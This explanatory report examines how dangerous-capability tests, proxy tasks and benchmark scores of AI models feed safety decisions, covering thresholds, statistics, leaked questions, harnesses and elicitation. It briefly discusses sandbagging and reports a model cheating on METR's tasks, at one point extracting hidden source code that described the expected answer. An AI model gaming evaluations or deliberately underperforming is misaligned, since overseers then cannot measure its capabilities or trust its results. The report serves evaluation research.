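# Benchmark gains and proxy tests as evidence of dangerous AI capabilities, and when they justify a safety response

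## What dangerous-capability tests are and how a score becomes a decision

A dangerous-capability test estimates whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could help cause severe harm. AI developers, government institutes and independent researchers run these tests, usually before a developer releases a new model. Most tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, or a model's ability to do AI research on its own. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

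Nobody can test for harm of that kind directly. Asking volunteers to make a pathogen, or letting a model attack a working power grid, would be a crime and might cause the disaster itself. Testers therefore use proxy tasks, which are safe to run and stand in for dangerous ones. For example, a volunteer works with harmless biological material, or a model attacks software built for the test. Even the most realistic tests often rely on proxies, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of testing practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers.

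To choose a proxy, testers need a threat model, which describes how a certain kind of actor could use a model's help to cause a specific harm. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual routine. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for them, and try to get the model to perform those tasks. If the model can perform them, the evaluators trigger some action, such as withholding the model.

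### Forms of test

The quickest test is a question set, or benchmark. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, for instance, contains questions about biology, chemistry and computer security related to what a malicious person might want to know. A computer can mark the answers, so a developer can have results within days.

Agent tasks give the model tools and a job to finish. In SWE-bench, the model has to fix real bugs in published software. In a "capture the flag" exercise, it has to break into a small, deliberately weak system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Simulated networks come closer to a whole attack. Testers build an isolated computer environment and see whether the model can find weaknesses and link them without human guidance.

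In expert probing, or red teaming, a specialist acts as the attacker and can follow up on a partly useful answer, which isn't possible with a fixed list of questions.

Trials with human participants measure uplift, the improvement in a person's or team's results that access to a model causes, against a stated baseline such as internet search. A researcher at METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, ran one with the laboratory group Active Site. They recruited 153 novices, randomly assigned them to use either AI models or the internet only, and watched them attempt basic molecular biology for eight weeks. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is less than some benchmarks cost to build. Time was a bigger obstacle than money, because the work took four people more than a year and developers launched four new frontier models (the most capable of their day) while the trial was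 running.

### The chain from score to decision

A developer who wants to act on any of these results has to reason along a chain:

score on a sample of tasks → success rate on that kind of task → capability of the model → effect on an actor → change in the risk of harm → decision

Each arrow is an inference, and each can fail for reasons of its own.

A model's score can differ from its true success rate by chance, because a test may contain few tasks and the model's answers vary between runs. Contamination, where the test questions were in the model's training data, can also cause a difference. Two models' scores on the same benchmark may also differ because their developers ran it with different prompts and software.

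Even an accurate success rate can understate a model's capability if the model refused to answer, lacked a tool it needed, or deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. The result therefore depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and number of attempts testers use to get a model's best performance. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings, with the best supporting software available. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better techniques after release.

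The rate can also overstate a model's capability if the tasks require an easier skill than the one the test is supposed to measure. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers often under-assess it. Barnett and Thiergart describe a related problem with treating failure as reassurance. Failing a proxy task shows that a model can't do the dangerous task only if the dangerous task requires the skill the proxy tests, so the inference fails if there is an unforeseen way to do the task without that skill.

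A high score can overstate the risk, because a capable model may make no difference to an actor who could have found the same help with a search engine or who can't tell its good advice from its bad. Tests of single models can also understate it, because someone might combine two models with complementary strengths to get past an obstacle that neither could overcome alone.

Even if a model helps an actor, the risk of harm may barely change. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a capability "dangerous" only if it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. One such constraint is access to hazardous materials and specialised facilities, and a model that explains a laboratory method well may not make that access any easier. Trials with participants tend to hide this because the organisers supply the laboratory, the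 materials and a clear goal, all of which a real attacker has to find. The risk also depends on how many people would try to cause harm.

Measurement alone can't settle the last step, from a rise in risk to a safety response. A safety response is any burdensome measure that a developer or government takes because of a measured capability, such as filters, restricted access, stronger security, a delay or a pause. Whether a given rise in risk warrants one depends on the burden it imposes and on whether the developer can reverse a release that turns out badly. Developers publish test results and risk judgments in a system card, a report that accompanies the model, but they don't always show their reasoning. The essay *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* complains that OpenAI never explained how it got from o3's biology scores to its conclusion, or which scores would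 have changed that conclusion.

### What counts as evidence

The word "evidence" covers several things in these arguments. Statistical evidence is evidence that a measured score or difference is not due to chance in the sample of tasks or runs. Causal evidence is evidence that access to the model changes an outcome, compared with what would have happened without it. Practical evidence is evidence that the change is large enough, under real conditions, to alter the risk of harm. Mechanistic understanding is an explanation of how the model produces a behaviour internally. (The path from the model's output to a harm in the world belongs to the threat model. People can know that path well and know nothing about the model's insides.)

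A proxy task can differ greatly from the dangerous task it stands for. Suppose that growing a pure yeast culture at home is the proxy for some dangerous laboratory job.

- A new model answers 640 of 1,000 questions about yeast correctly, where its predecessor answered 560. Chance would rarely produce a gap that size, so this is statistical evidence. No person has used the model to grow anything.
- One amateur fails for a week with only the web to help her. The model then identifies an obscure fault in her incubator, she repairs it, and the culture grows. That is decent causal evidence about her, from a sample of one, and hardly anybody else owns that incubator.
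- None of the three amateur clubs in a town could do the whole job last month, and this month all three did it in their own kitchens. In the dangerous job, a change that large would matter. But three clubs are too few to exclude luck, and a cheap yeast kit went on sale the same week, so the model may have had nothing to do with it.
- A researcher traces, inside the model, how a description of a cloudy flask leads to the answer "contaminated". She can explain that answer without knowing how often the model is right or whether its advice helps anyone.

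A large randomised trial can provide both statistical and causal evidence, but it may still leave the practical question unanswered.

### How capability thresholds work

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published safety frameworks that describe how test results will affect decisions to release a model or develop it further. The frameworks center on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability, set in advance, at which the developer says it will add safeguards or stop.

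OpenAI's framework has two such levels. High covers capabilities that significantly increase existing risks. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help towards creating a known threat, beyond the help available from 2021 tools. OpenAI must then put security controls and protections against misuse in place before releasing the model. Critical covers capabilities that open a new kind of route to severe harm, such as enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel biological agent. At that level, OpenAI also promises safeguards during development and says it will halt further development until it has specified adequate ones. In September 2026, it placed a model at Critical for the first time, in cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*). OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI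 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

These thresholds sit at different points on the chain. The High threshold in biology concerns an effect on an actor, so no benchmark score can meet it. The Critical threshold in cybersecurity mostly concerns what a model can do to well-defended systems without human help, a capability that a test can come much closer to measuring.

OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each of its automated tests. This is a score, chosen beforehand, that suggests the model may have reached the actual capability threshold. The results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which can conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive" such as expert red teaming or a laboratory study. The group considers how sound the tests are as well as the scores, and the company's leadership makes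 the final decision. OpenAI says it will start work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross the threshold, without waiting for the formal finding.

Other developers' procedures look broadly similar. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers often start by comparing the new model with an older one they already consider safe. If the new model isn't clearly weaker, they test it on bottlenecks, the specific skills that experts believe attackers need but lack. If the model seems able to remove every known bottleneck, they may simulate a large part of the attack, with and without the model. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some safeguards before a model reaches any of its "critical capability levels", and in April 2026 it added another set of levels in some domains.

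A more recent proposal would put a threshold near the start of the chain. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), argued for a shared standard that draws on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next fragment of text. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about and misses the large gains that models make by reasoning step by step before they answer. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* therefore recommends using it alongside other evaluations. Rival companies might find a perplexity limit easier to share, but they would still have to make nearly every inference about harm.

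### Why high scores have made the problem urgent

For several years developers rarely had to work through every step from a test score to a decision, because models did badly at the first step. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* calls this argument "safety-through-incompetence". If a novice would need expert-level troubleshooting to build a weapon, and the model troubleshoots worse than an expert, then the model can't supply what the novice lacks. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that, until then, its models' limitations had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy.

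That is an argument for ruling out, which means showing that a model has not reached a threshold. Ruling in means showing that it has, and it carries a separate burden of proof. Anthropic's biology tests have thresholds for both, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). A low score can rule a threshold out if the elicitation was good and the dangerous task requires the tested skill. Many safety arguments assume that a model that did not show a capability probably can't cause harm with it, according to Barnett and Thiergart's follow-up paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024).

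Scores have since risen. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. The METR researcher writes that AI models now outperform experts on most of the biology benchmarks that developers had used to rule out risk. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

A score like that rules out the old argument for "no", but it doesn't justify a "yes", because a person may need many other things besides good answers. The best illustration so far is the Active Site trial, which gave novices access to models from around mid-2025. Models were already beating experts on paper by then, yet access had no significant effect on whether novices completed all three core tasks. The result surprised most of the experts who had made forecasts. The researcher warns, though, that such a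 trial could underestimate how much a model can help people who have had longer to learn how to use it.

Cybersecurity testers describe the same gap. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that Armadin's AI agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. He said the field was still "very far away" from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), a research group that studies AI testing, considers a saturated benchmark of doubtful validity the worst case, because it leads people to think they have settled a question about capability when they haven't.

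Harder tests would help for a while. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal essay by a METR researcher, estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks that each take a skilled person 32 hours. Having people attempt each task twice, for comparison, would take 3,200 hours of specialist time and easily cost more than a million dollars, and models might saturate the tasks before the set was complete. According to the essay, it is likely that by mid-2027, at the current pace, no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier will rule out dangerous capabilities in a frontier model. Uplift trials, surveys of experts and outside auditors could partly replace benchmarks. But they can provide reassurance only while models lack dangerous capabilities, because an accurate test of a dangerous model would not rule those capabilities out.

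## Whether a score gain is real and measured like for like

Suppose a new model answers 68 of 100 test questions correctly and its predecessor answered 60. The gain may be due to chance, or the two models may not have taken quite the same test. Statistical methods can account for chance, but they can't reveal a leaked answer or a change of software, which mattered far more than chance in some prominent cases from 2026.

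### Error bars on a score and on a gain

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool that the testers could have used. The standard error estimates how much a score would typically vary from one such sample to the next. When every answer is either right or wrong, it is

√( p × (1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For 60 out of 100, that comes to 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so here it runs from about 50 to 70. Over many repetitions, 95% of such intervals should contain the model's true success rate.

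If the two models answered separate samples of questions, their errors combine:

standard error of the gain = √( SE₁² + SE₂² )

For scores of 60 and 68, the standard error of the difference is 6.8 points, so the 95% interval for the eight-point gain runs from about −5 to +21. A reader who knows only the two totals can't narrow that interval much.

Usually, though, both models have answered the same questions, so testers can compare them question by question. The paired standard error is the standard deviation of the differences on each question (+1, 0 or −1) divided by √n. It's smaller than the unpaired one as long as the models tend to get the same questions wrong. Suppose the new model gets 12 questions right that the old one got wrong, gets 4 wrong that the old one got right, and matches it on the other 84. The paired standard error is then 3.9 points, so the interval shrinks to about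 0 to 16.

Its lower end is 0.3, so the gain just passes the usual test of statistical significance. However, it misses the conventional 5% cut-off on an exact test, which considers only the 16 questions on which the models differ. These split 12 to 4, and 16 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 8% of the time (p ≈ 0.08).

The two methods disagree because the interval relies on a bell-curve approximation, which doesn't work well with only 16 informative questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests to see how often such intervals contained the true value. At 100 questions, intervals that should have contained it 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The intervals were less reliable on smaller tests, and they have zero width when a model gets everything right or everything wrong. For a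 single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula that works better on small samples. For a model that answers all 100 questions correctly, it gives a range of about 96% to 100%. For comparisons they prefer Bayesian methods, partly because they found some exact tests overly cautious.

Each number in the example supports a different claim:

- From the unpaired interval, nobody can claim a gain, and nobody can claim that there wasn't one.
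- The paired interval makes a gain likely, but leaves its size anywhere between almost nothing and twice the observed eight points.
- The exact test shows that if the two models were equally good at such questions, a split this lopsided would still turn up about one time in 13. It does not show that the gain has an 8% chance of being false.

Calculating the probability that the new model is better requires an assumption about how plausible a gain was beforehand. If every possible share of gains among the changed answers was equally plausible, the probability is about 98%. So the same data can miss the 5% cut-off and still make an improvement very likely.

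This matters when a developer compares a new model with an older one that it already considers safe. Here, the developer could report "no significant increase" even though the data are compatible with a gain of 16 points. Ruling out a dangerous gain requires looking at the upper end of the interval.

A test with more questions would narrow the margin of error. Miller calculates that a test needs 969 independent questions to detect a three-point gain 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate. That calculation seems to contain an error, because with the correlation of 0.5 that Miller assumes between the models' scores, the answer should be about 730. Many tests of advanced capabilities have only tens or hundreds of questions, because experts have to write them.

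### Related questions, repeated runs and the best of many

All these formulas assume that the questions are independent, but questions often come in groups, such as ten about one passage or ten bugs from one program. If nine of the new model's 12 gains were on questions about the same passage, those nine may all result from a better reading of that passage. Miller recalculated the standard errors for several reading and mathematics tests to account for this grouping. For one reading test, the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

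The usual correction for grouped questions divides the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per group and ρ measures how similar a model's results are within a group. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) found a ρ of about 0.74 for school mathematics problems that share a template and differ in details such as the numbers. At that level, a hundred problems from ten templates give only about as much information as 13 independent ones. When Qiu repeatedly drew tests of that kind, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. This is much worse than the failure Bowyer and colleagues found at 100 questions, so a tester with time to fix only one of these problems should probably fix this one. The effect varies a lot, though. For software bugs grouped by program, Qiu found a ρ of about 0.04, and 40 bugs from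 two programs gave about as much information as 26 random ones.

A model may also, by chance, answer the same question differently on another run. Some of the 12 gains and 4 losses might come from this variation, and running the old model twice would show how many such changes to expect. Testers can reduce the noise by asking each question several times and averaging the answers. Miller shows that if question difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half. More repeats can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because they don't add questions.

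Repeated runs mislead when a developer reports only the best one. If a model answers the same 100 questions ten times, again with evenly spread difficulty, its best total will exceed its average by about six points through luck alone, nearly as much as the gain in the example. The same happens when a developer tries ten prompts that make no real difference and reports the best, or picks the most impressive result from a long list of benchmarks. With 20 independent benchmarks and no change in the model, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" difference is about 64%.

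Trying many prompts is still part of good elicitation. A fair comparison requires giving the older model as many tries and retesting the best-scoring prompt on new questions.

### Leaked and faulty questions

SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task version of the bug-fixing test, shows how a statistically solid gain can mislead. The best published score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Even the unpaired interval for that gain, roughly 1 to 11 points, excludes zero if the tasks are independent. Yet in February 2026 OpenAI, which had created this version, told other developers to stop using it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons.

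One is that many of the remaining tasks were faulty. A model passes a task if its fix satisfies a set of hidden software checks. OpenAI took 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In about a third of the 138, the checks required details that a correct fix didn't need, such as a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned. In about another fifth, the checks tested for features that the description had left out.

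OpenAI chose those 138 tasks because a model had struggled with them, so the 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it still means that 82 tasks were flawed, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model working honestly from the task descriptions would have trouble scoring much above 84%, however good it was at programming.

OpenAI's other reason was that a model that had seen the answers could score higher. The tasks come from public software that AI developers use as training data. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required an option called "edit_only", and GPT-5.2 named the release that had added it in its written reasoning. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description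 for some tasks.

The six-point rise amounts to 30 tasks, about as many as the near-impossible ones that GPT-5.2 solved. This may be a coincidence, since there is no evidence that they were the same tasks. The audit shows that leakage happened and that it can help a model pass, but not how many points it added. OpenAI's conclusion that further gains no longer reflect meaningful improvement therefore goes somewhat beyond its numbers. Still, the audit is a good reason not to read the gain as six points of extra programming ability.

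A common check for leakage is to drop every question that has been public and see whether the score falls. In March 2026, METR (2026) tried this on its own software tasks. Claude Opus 4.6's result fell by 40%, while most other models' results hardly moved. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of tasks about optimising AI code. Opus 4.6 also does well on this kind of work elsewhere, and Anthropic said it hadn't trained on the tasks. METR suspects the fall mostly reflects how much a few tasks can sway the result, rather than leakage.

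### Changed tools

A harness is the software that gives a model the test task, carries out the model's actions and determines what it can remember. The same model can score very differently in different harnesses.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes it, compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the low score to the official harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time, and it dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of dropping them, the same model's score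 on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses when the model came out in September. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses the memory features that OpenAI designed for its models. Each figure is the best result from six settings for how long the model reasons. Picking the best result hardly affects the higher figure, since all six adapter scores were above 96%. Even with reasoning switched off, Astra scored far higher with the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

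Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage did too. But the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7%. That gain of about 55 points is still enormous, but the mismatched comparison made it look like 92.

The 62.7% score is not necessarily the true one. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and it's the better choice for that. For a safety decision, the higher score may be more relevant, because people who use the model also get the developer's memory features.

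Less visible changes to how a benchmark is run can also make scores hard to compare. According to its page *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group Epoch AI significantly upgraded its harness for that benchmark in February 2026 and runs only 484 of the 500 tasks. Its score for a model tested after the upgrade is therefore not directly comparable with its score for another model tested in January, or with a developer's reported score on all 500 tasks.

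### Changed scoring

Even when the model, tasks and tools stay the same, the result can depend on how the testers score it. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol and caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

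| How METR treated the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

None of these treatments is clearly right. Marking a cheating attempt as a failure assumes the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which nobody knows. Marking it as a success credits the model with work it skipped. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. The choice also affects how Sol compares with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

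METR called none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and didn't reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be correct, but the time-horizon test did little to support it.

Even without cheating, the statistical analysis can change the result. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's success rate on tasks of increasing length, and takes the length at which the curve crosses 50% as the model's horizon. In March it corrected a mistake in the fitting, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% without any new test runs. METR's note on the correction also describes a case in which better results lowered the score. Opus 4.6 had failed a few tasks that take a person under 15 minutes.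 When METR changed those failures to successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the failures had flattened the curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

The longest tasks also have the least certain lengths. METR (2026) timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the lengths of the rest. For Opus 4.6, the strongest model in METR's March analysis, changing the shape of the curve moved the horizon by a factor of about 1.5. METR considers the small number and narrow mix of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these choices.

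### Ceilings and unequal points

A benchmark becomes saturated as models improve and its difficult tasks run out. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes saturation from stagnation, where the top models' scores are just as close together but well below the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. Stagnation may mean that current models share a weakness, or that the test is noisy or faulty. Saturation and stagnation are often hard to tell apart in practice because few benchmarks come with an estimate of their real maximum score. For example, the real maximum on SWE-bench Verified was probably well below 100%.

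Akhtar and colleagues judged 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks to be saturated, with older benchmarks saturated more often than newer ones. The exact count is somewhat uncertain because more than three-quarters of the benchmarks moved into a different category when they changed how much weight their index gave to test size, although the benchmarks' order stayed much the same.

Models have also begun to reach the maximum score on cybersecurity tests. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, notes that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a security benchmark on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes this as the limit of what the test can measure. Astra's successor can't score higher even if it is better at breaking into computers, so another 100% would be no evidence that its abilities had stopped growing. The 21.5-point gap may also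 understate Astra's lead over Sol, because the test had no harder tasks.

The same point gain can reflect different gains in ability, even below the ceiling. Going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of a model's failures, while going from 94% to 99% removes five-sixths of them. METR's curve can be used to convert score gains into hours. In its simplest version, the odds of success on a task equal the model's time horizon divided by the task's length. On one-hour tasks, a rise from 50% to 60% then means the horizon has grown from 1 hour to 1.5 hours, while a rise from 89% to 99% means it has grown from about 8 hours to 99.

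These hours depend on the assumed curve, and failures on easy tasks suggest that real models' curves are flatter. Faulty questions also distort the estimate most when scores are near 100%. With 100 one-hour tasks, a single broken check would make a model with a horizon of 1,000 hours look like one with a horizon of 99.

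## What success and failure on a test say about a capability

An accurate score records what a model did on particular tasks with a particular set-up. Safety decisions depend on what the model could do, and inferring that from a score requires some view of what a capability is. Testers often don't state their view, although Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, showed that a model's reported performance can depend strongly on it.

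### Capability and performance

In 2024 the philosophers Harding and Sharadin proposed a definition of capability that later work on AI testing has taken up. As *Just aware enough* (2026) summarises it, a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tries". Trying in this sense doesn't require intentions. A model counts as trying to find a software bug if looking for bugs explains its answer better than any alternative, such as repeating a memorised answer. A tester can check this by moving the bug to another line, which should change the answer, and by only rewording the request, which shouldn't.

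Performance is what a model shows on one occasion, and a model can fail a test without lacking the capability, as *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) points out. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because the question's wording confuses her. A base model, which hasn't had the training that makes a chatbot follow instructions, may fail such a test because it can't answer in the required format. It may still assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the others.

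A model that writes a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software weakness) once in a hundred attempts is too unreliable to have the capability under the definition. But an attacker can have a program try every attempt on a copy of the target and keep the one that works, and the model and the program together may be reliable enough for him. How reliable a model must be to matter therefore depends on how much a failed attempt sets the actor back and whether he can tell a success from a failure. One success in 100 runs also leaves the rate very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 18.

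If a model fails a test but passes with a better prompt, it had the capability all along, since it would have succeeded under appropriate conditions, unless the prompt gave the answer away. For example, if the prompt in a bug-finding test names the faulty line, the model may only be copying, and would still name that line if the tester moved the bug. Success after extra training is harder to classify, because enough training could teach the model something new. If the model needed only a little training compared with what it took to build it, the capability was probably already there. For a safety decision, it may be more useful to ask whether an attacker could afford that training.

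A model that refuses isn't trying, so its refusals are no evidence that it would fail. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines a propensity as a systematic tendency to behave in a certain way, which would include refusing. More of a capability always improves performance, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak. This distinction oddly implies that a model that refuses under all possible conditions might still have a capability that nobody could ever use. Testers can't check all possible conditions, so they have good reason to treat a refusing model as capable until they have tested a version that doesn't refuse.

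### The elicitation gap

Barnett and Thiergart write in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that when a model completes a task, testers know for certain that it can do at least that much. *Agentic Large Language Models* denies that a single success establishes a capacity. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different claims. A verified success shows that the task is possible for that model with that set-up. It doesn't show that the model could repeat it or complete a variant of the task, and a lucky guess or a leaked answer might explain it. The weaker claim is enough for some dangerous tasks. For example, an attacker may need only one working exploit, regardless of whether the model worked it out or remembered it.

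A failure leaves more room for doubt than a success, because a better tester might have got more out of the model. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance testers get and the best that anyone could get from the same model. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the weaknesses of one common type on a security benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Project Naptime then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. Thousands more runs with the original set-up would have produced a very narrow interval around 5%, which would have been accurate for that set-up but far below what the model could do.

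Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests cannot place an upper limit on a capability, since nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has brought out a model's best performance. A model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task could still succeed if it learns the missing parts from material the user puts in the prompt. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) puts the idea in mathematical form. Testers treat the highest level of danger their tests reveal as a lower bound on the true level, and how close the bound is depends partly on luck and partly on how sensitive the tests are.

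An upper limit doesn't have to cover every conceivable method, though. Barnett and Thiergart accept that, for misuse, testers only have to get more out of a model than attackers could. Testers have some advantages, because they can work with a version that has had no safety training and can train it for the dangerous task. Those advantages largely disappear if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or someone steals them. Testers might also fail to match the specialists a state could employ. Barnett and Thiergart worry more about a model acting on its own, because it might use capabilities that no human tester had brought out.

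### What zero successes rule out

Even with perfect elicitation, a model might fail a short test by chance. If it succeeds on a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, the probability of no success in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound after a clean result:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all 20 runs of a test, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 14%. A model that succeeds on one run in seven would still fail all 20 about 5% of the time, so 20 failures can't rule out that success rate. The rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand formalised in 1983, approximates the bound as 3/n, where n is the number of runs.

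Excluding a rate of 1% takes 299 clean runs, and excluding a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared these requirements with eight public sets of safety tests. Seven were large enough to exclude a rate of 1%, but none were large enough to exclude 0.1%.

An actor who can try repeatedly may succeed even if each attempt is unlikely to. At a success rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To be 95% confident that someone with 100 attempts has less than a 5% chance of success, testers would have to show that the rate is below about 0.05%, which takes some 5,800 runs without a success. Meeting the same standard for other numbers of attempts takes about 58 such runs per attempt. Twenty runs without a success therefore provide very little reassurance about an actor who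 can keep trying.

Refusals don't count towards the total number of runs. If a model refused on 279 of 299 runs and failed on the other 20, the upper bound on its success rate is 14%, not the 1% that counting all 299 runs would give.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), treat the claim that a capability is absent as a hypothesis test. A developer chooses a threshold rate, runs n independent trials, counts the successes, and tests whether the true success rate is below the threshold. The method can still be used when some trials succeed, but it then requires more trials. Ruling out a 1% success rate takes 299 trials if none succeed and 473 if one does.

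A test of this kind can also fail to clear a model whose true success rate is below the threshold. If the true rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, the model will still succeed at least once in 299 runs about 26% of the time. The test's power, meaning its chance of clearing such a model, is therefore 74%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published results and found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities were underpowered for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The models in those reports may well be safe, but the tests were too small to show it.

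Testers can run fewer trials by checking the results as they arrive. In the sequential version of the test, the tester keeps comparing how well a dangerous rate and a safe rate explain the results so far, and stops when one explains them sufficiently better than the other. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent.

Testing many capabilities raises the number of clean runs each one needs, because the chance of wrongly clearing at least one grows with their number, just as a lucky result is more likely on a long list of benchmarks. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer two corrections. The simpler one, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted chance of error by the number of tests. With ten capabilities and a 1% threshold, each capability needs 528 clean runs instead of 299.

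### When runs are not independent

All these figures depend on the assumption of independent runs, which real tests often break. Suppose a tester draws 20 tasks from a large pool, runs each 15 times, and gets 300 failures. Two quite different models could have an average success rate of 1%:

- One model succeeds 1% of the time on every task. It would produce 300 failures only about 5% of the time, so the result counts heavily against it.
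- Another always succeeds on 1% of the tasks and never on the rest. It would produce 300 failures about 82% of the time, because repeating a task fourteen more times adds nothing.

The difference also matters to an attacker. If he makes 100 attempts at a single task, he has a 63% chance of success with the first model and a 1% chance with the second. If he instead tries 100 different tasks once each, his chance of at least one success is 63% with either model. A tester can therefore learn little from the 63% figure about an attacker's chance of breaking into one specific system without also knowing how success varies between systems.

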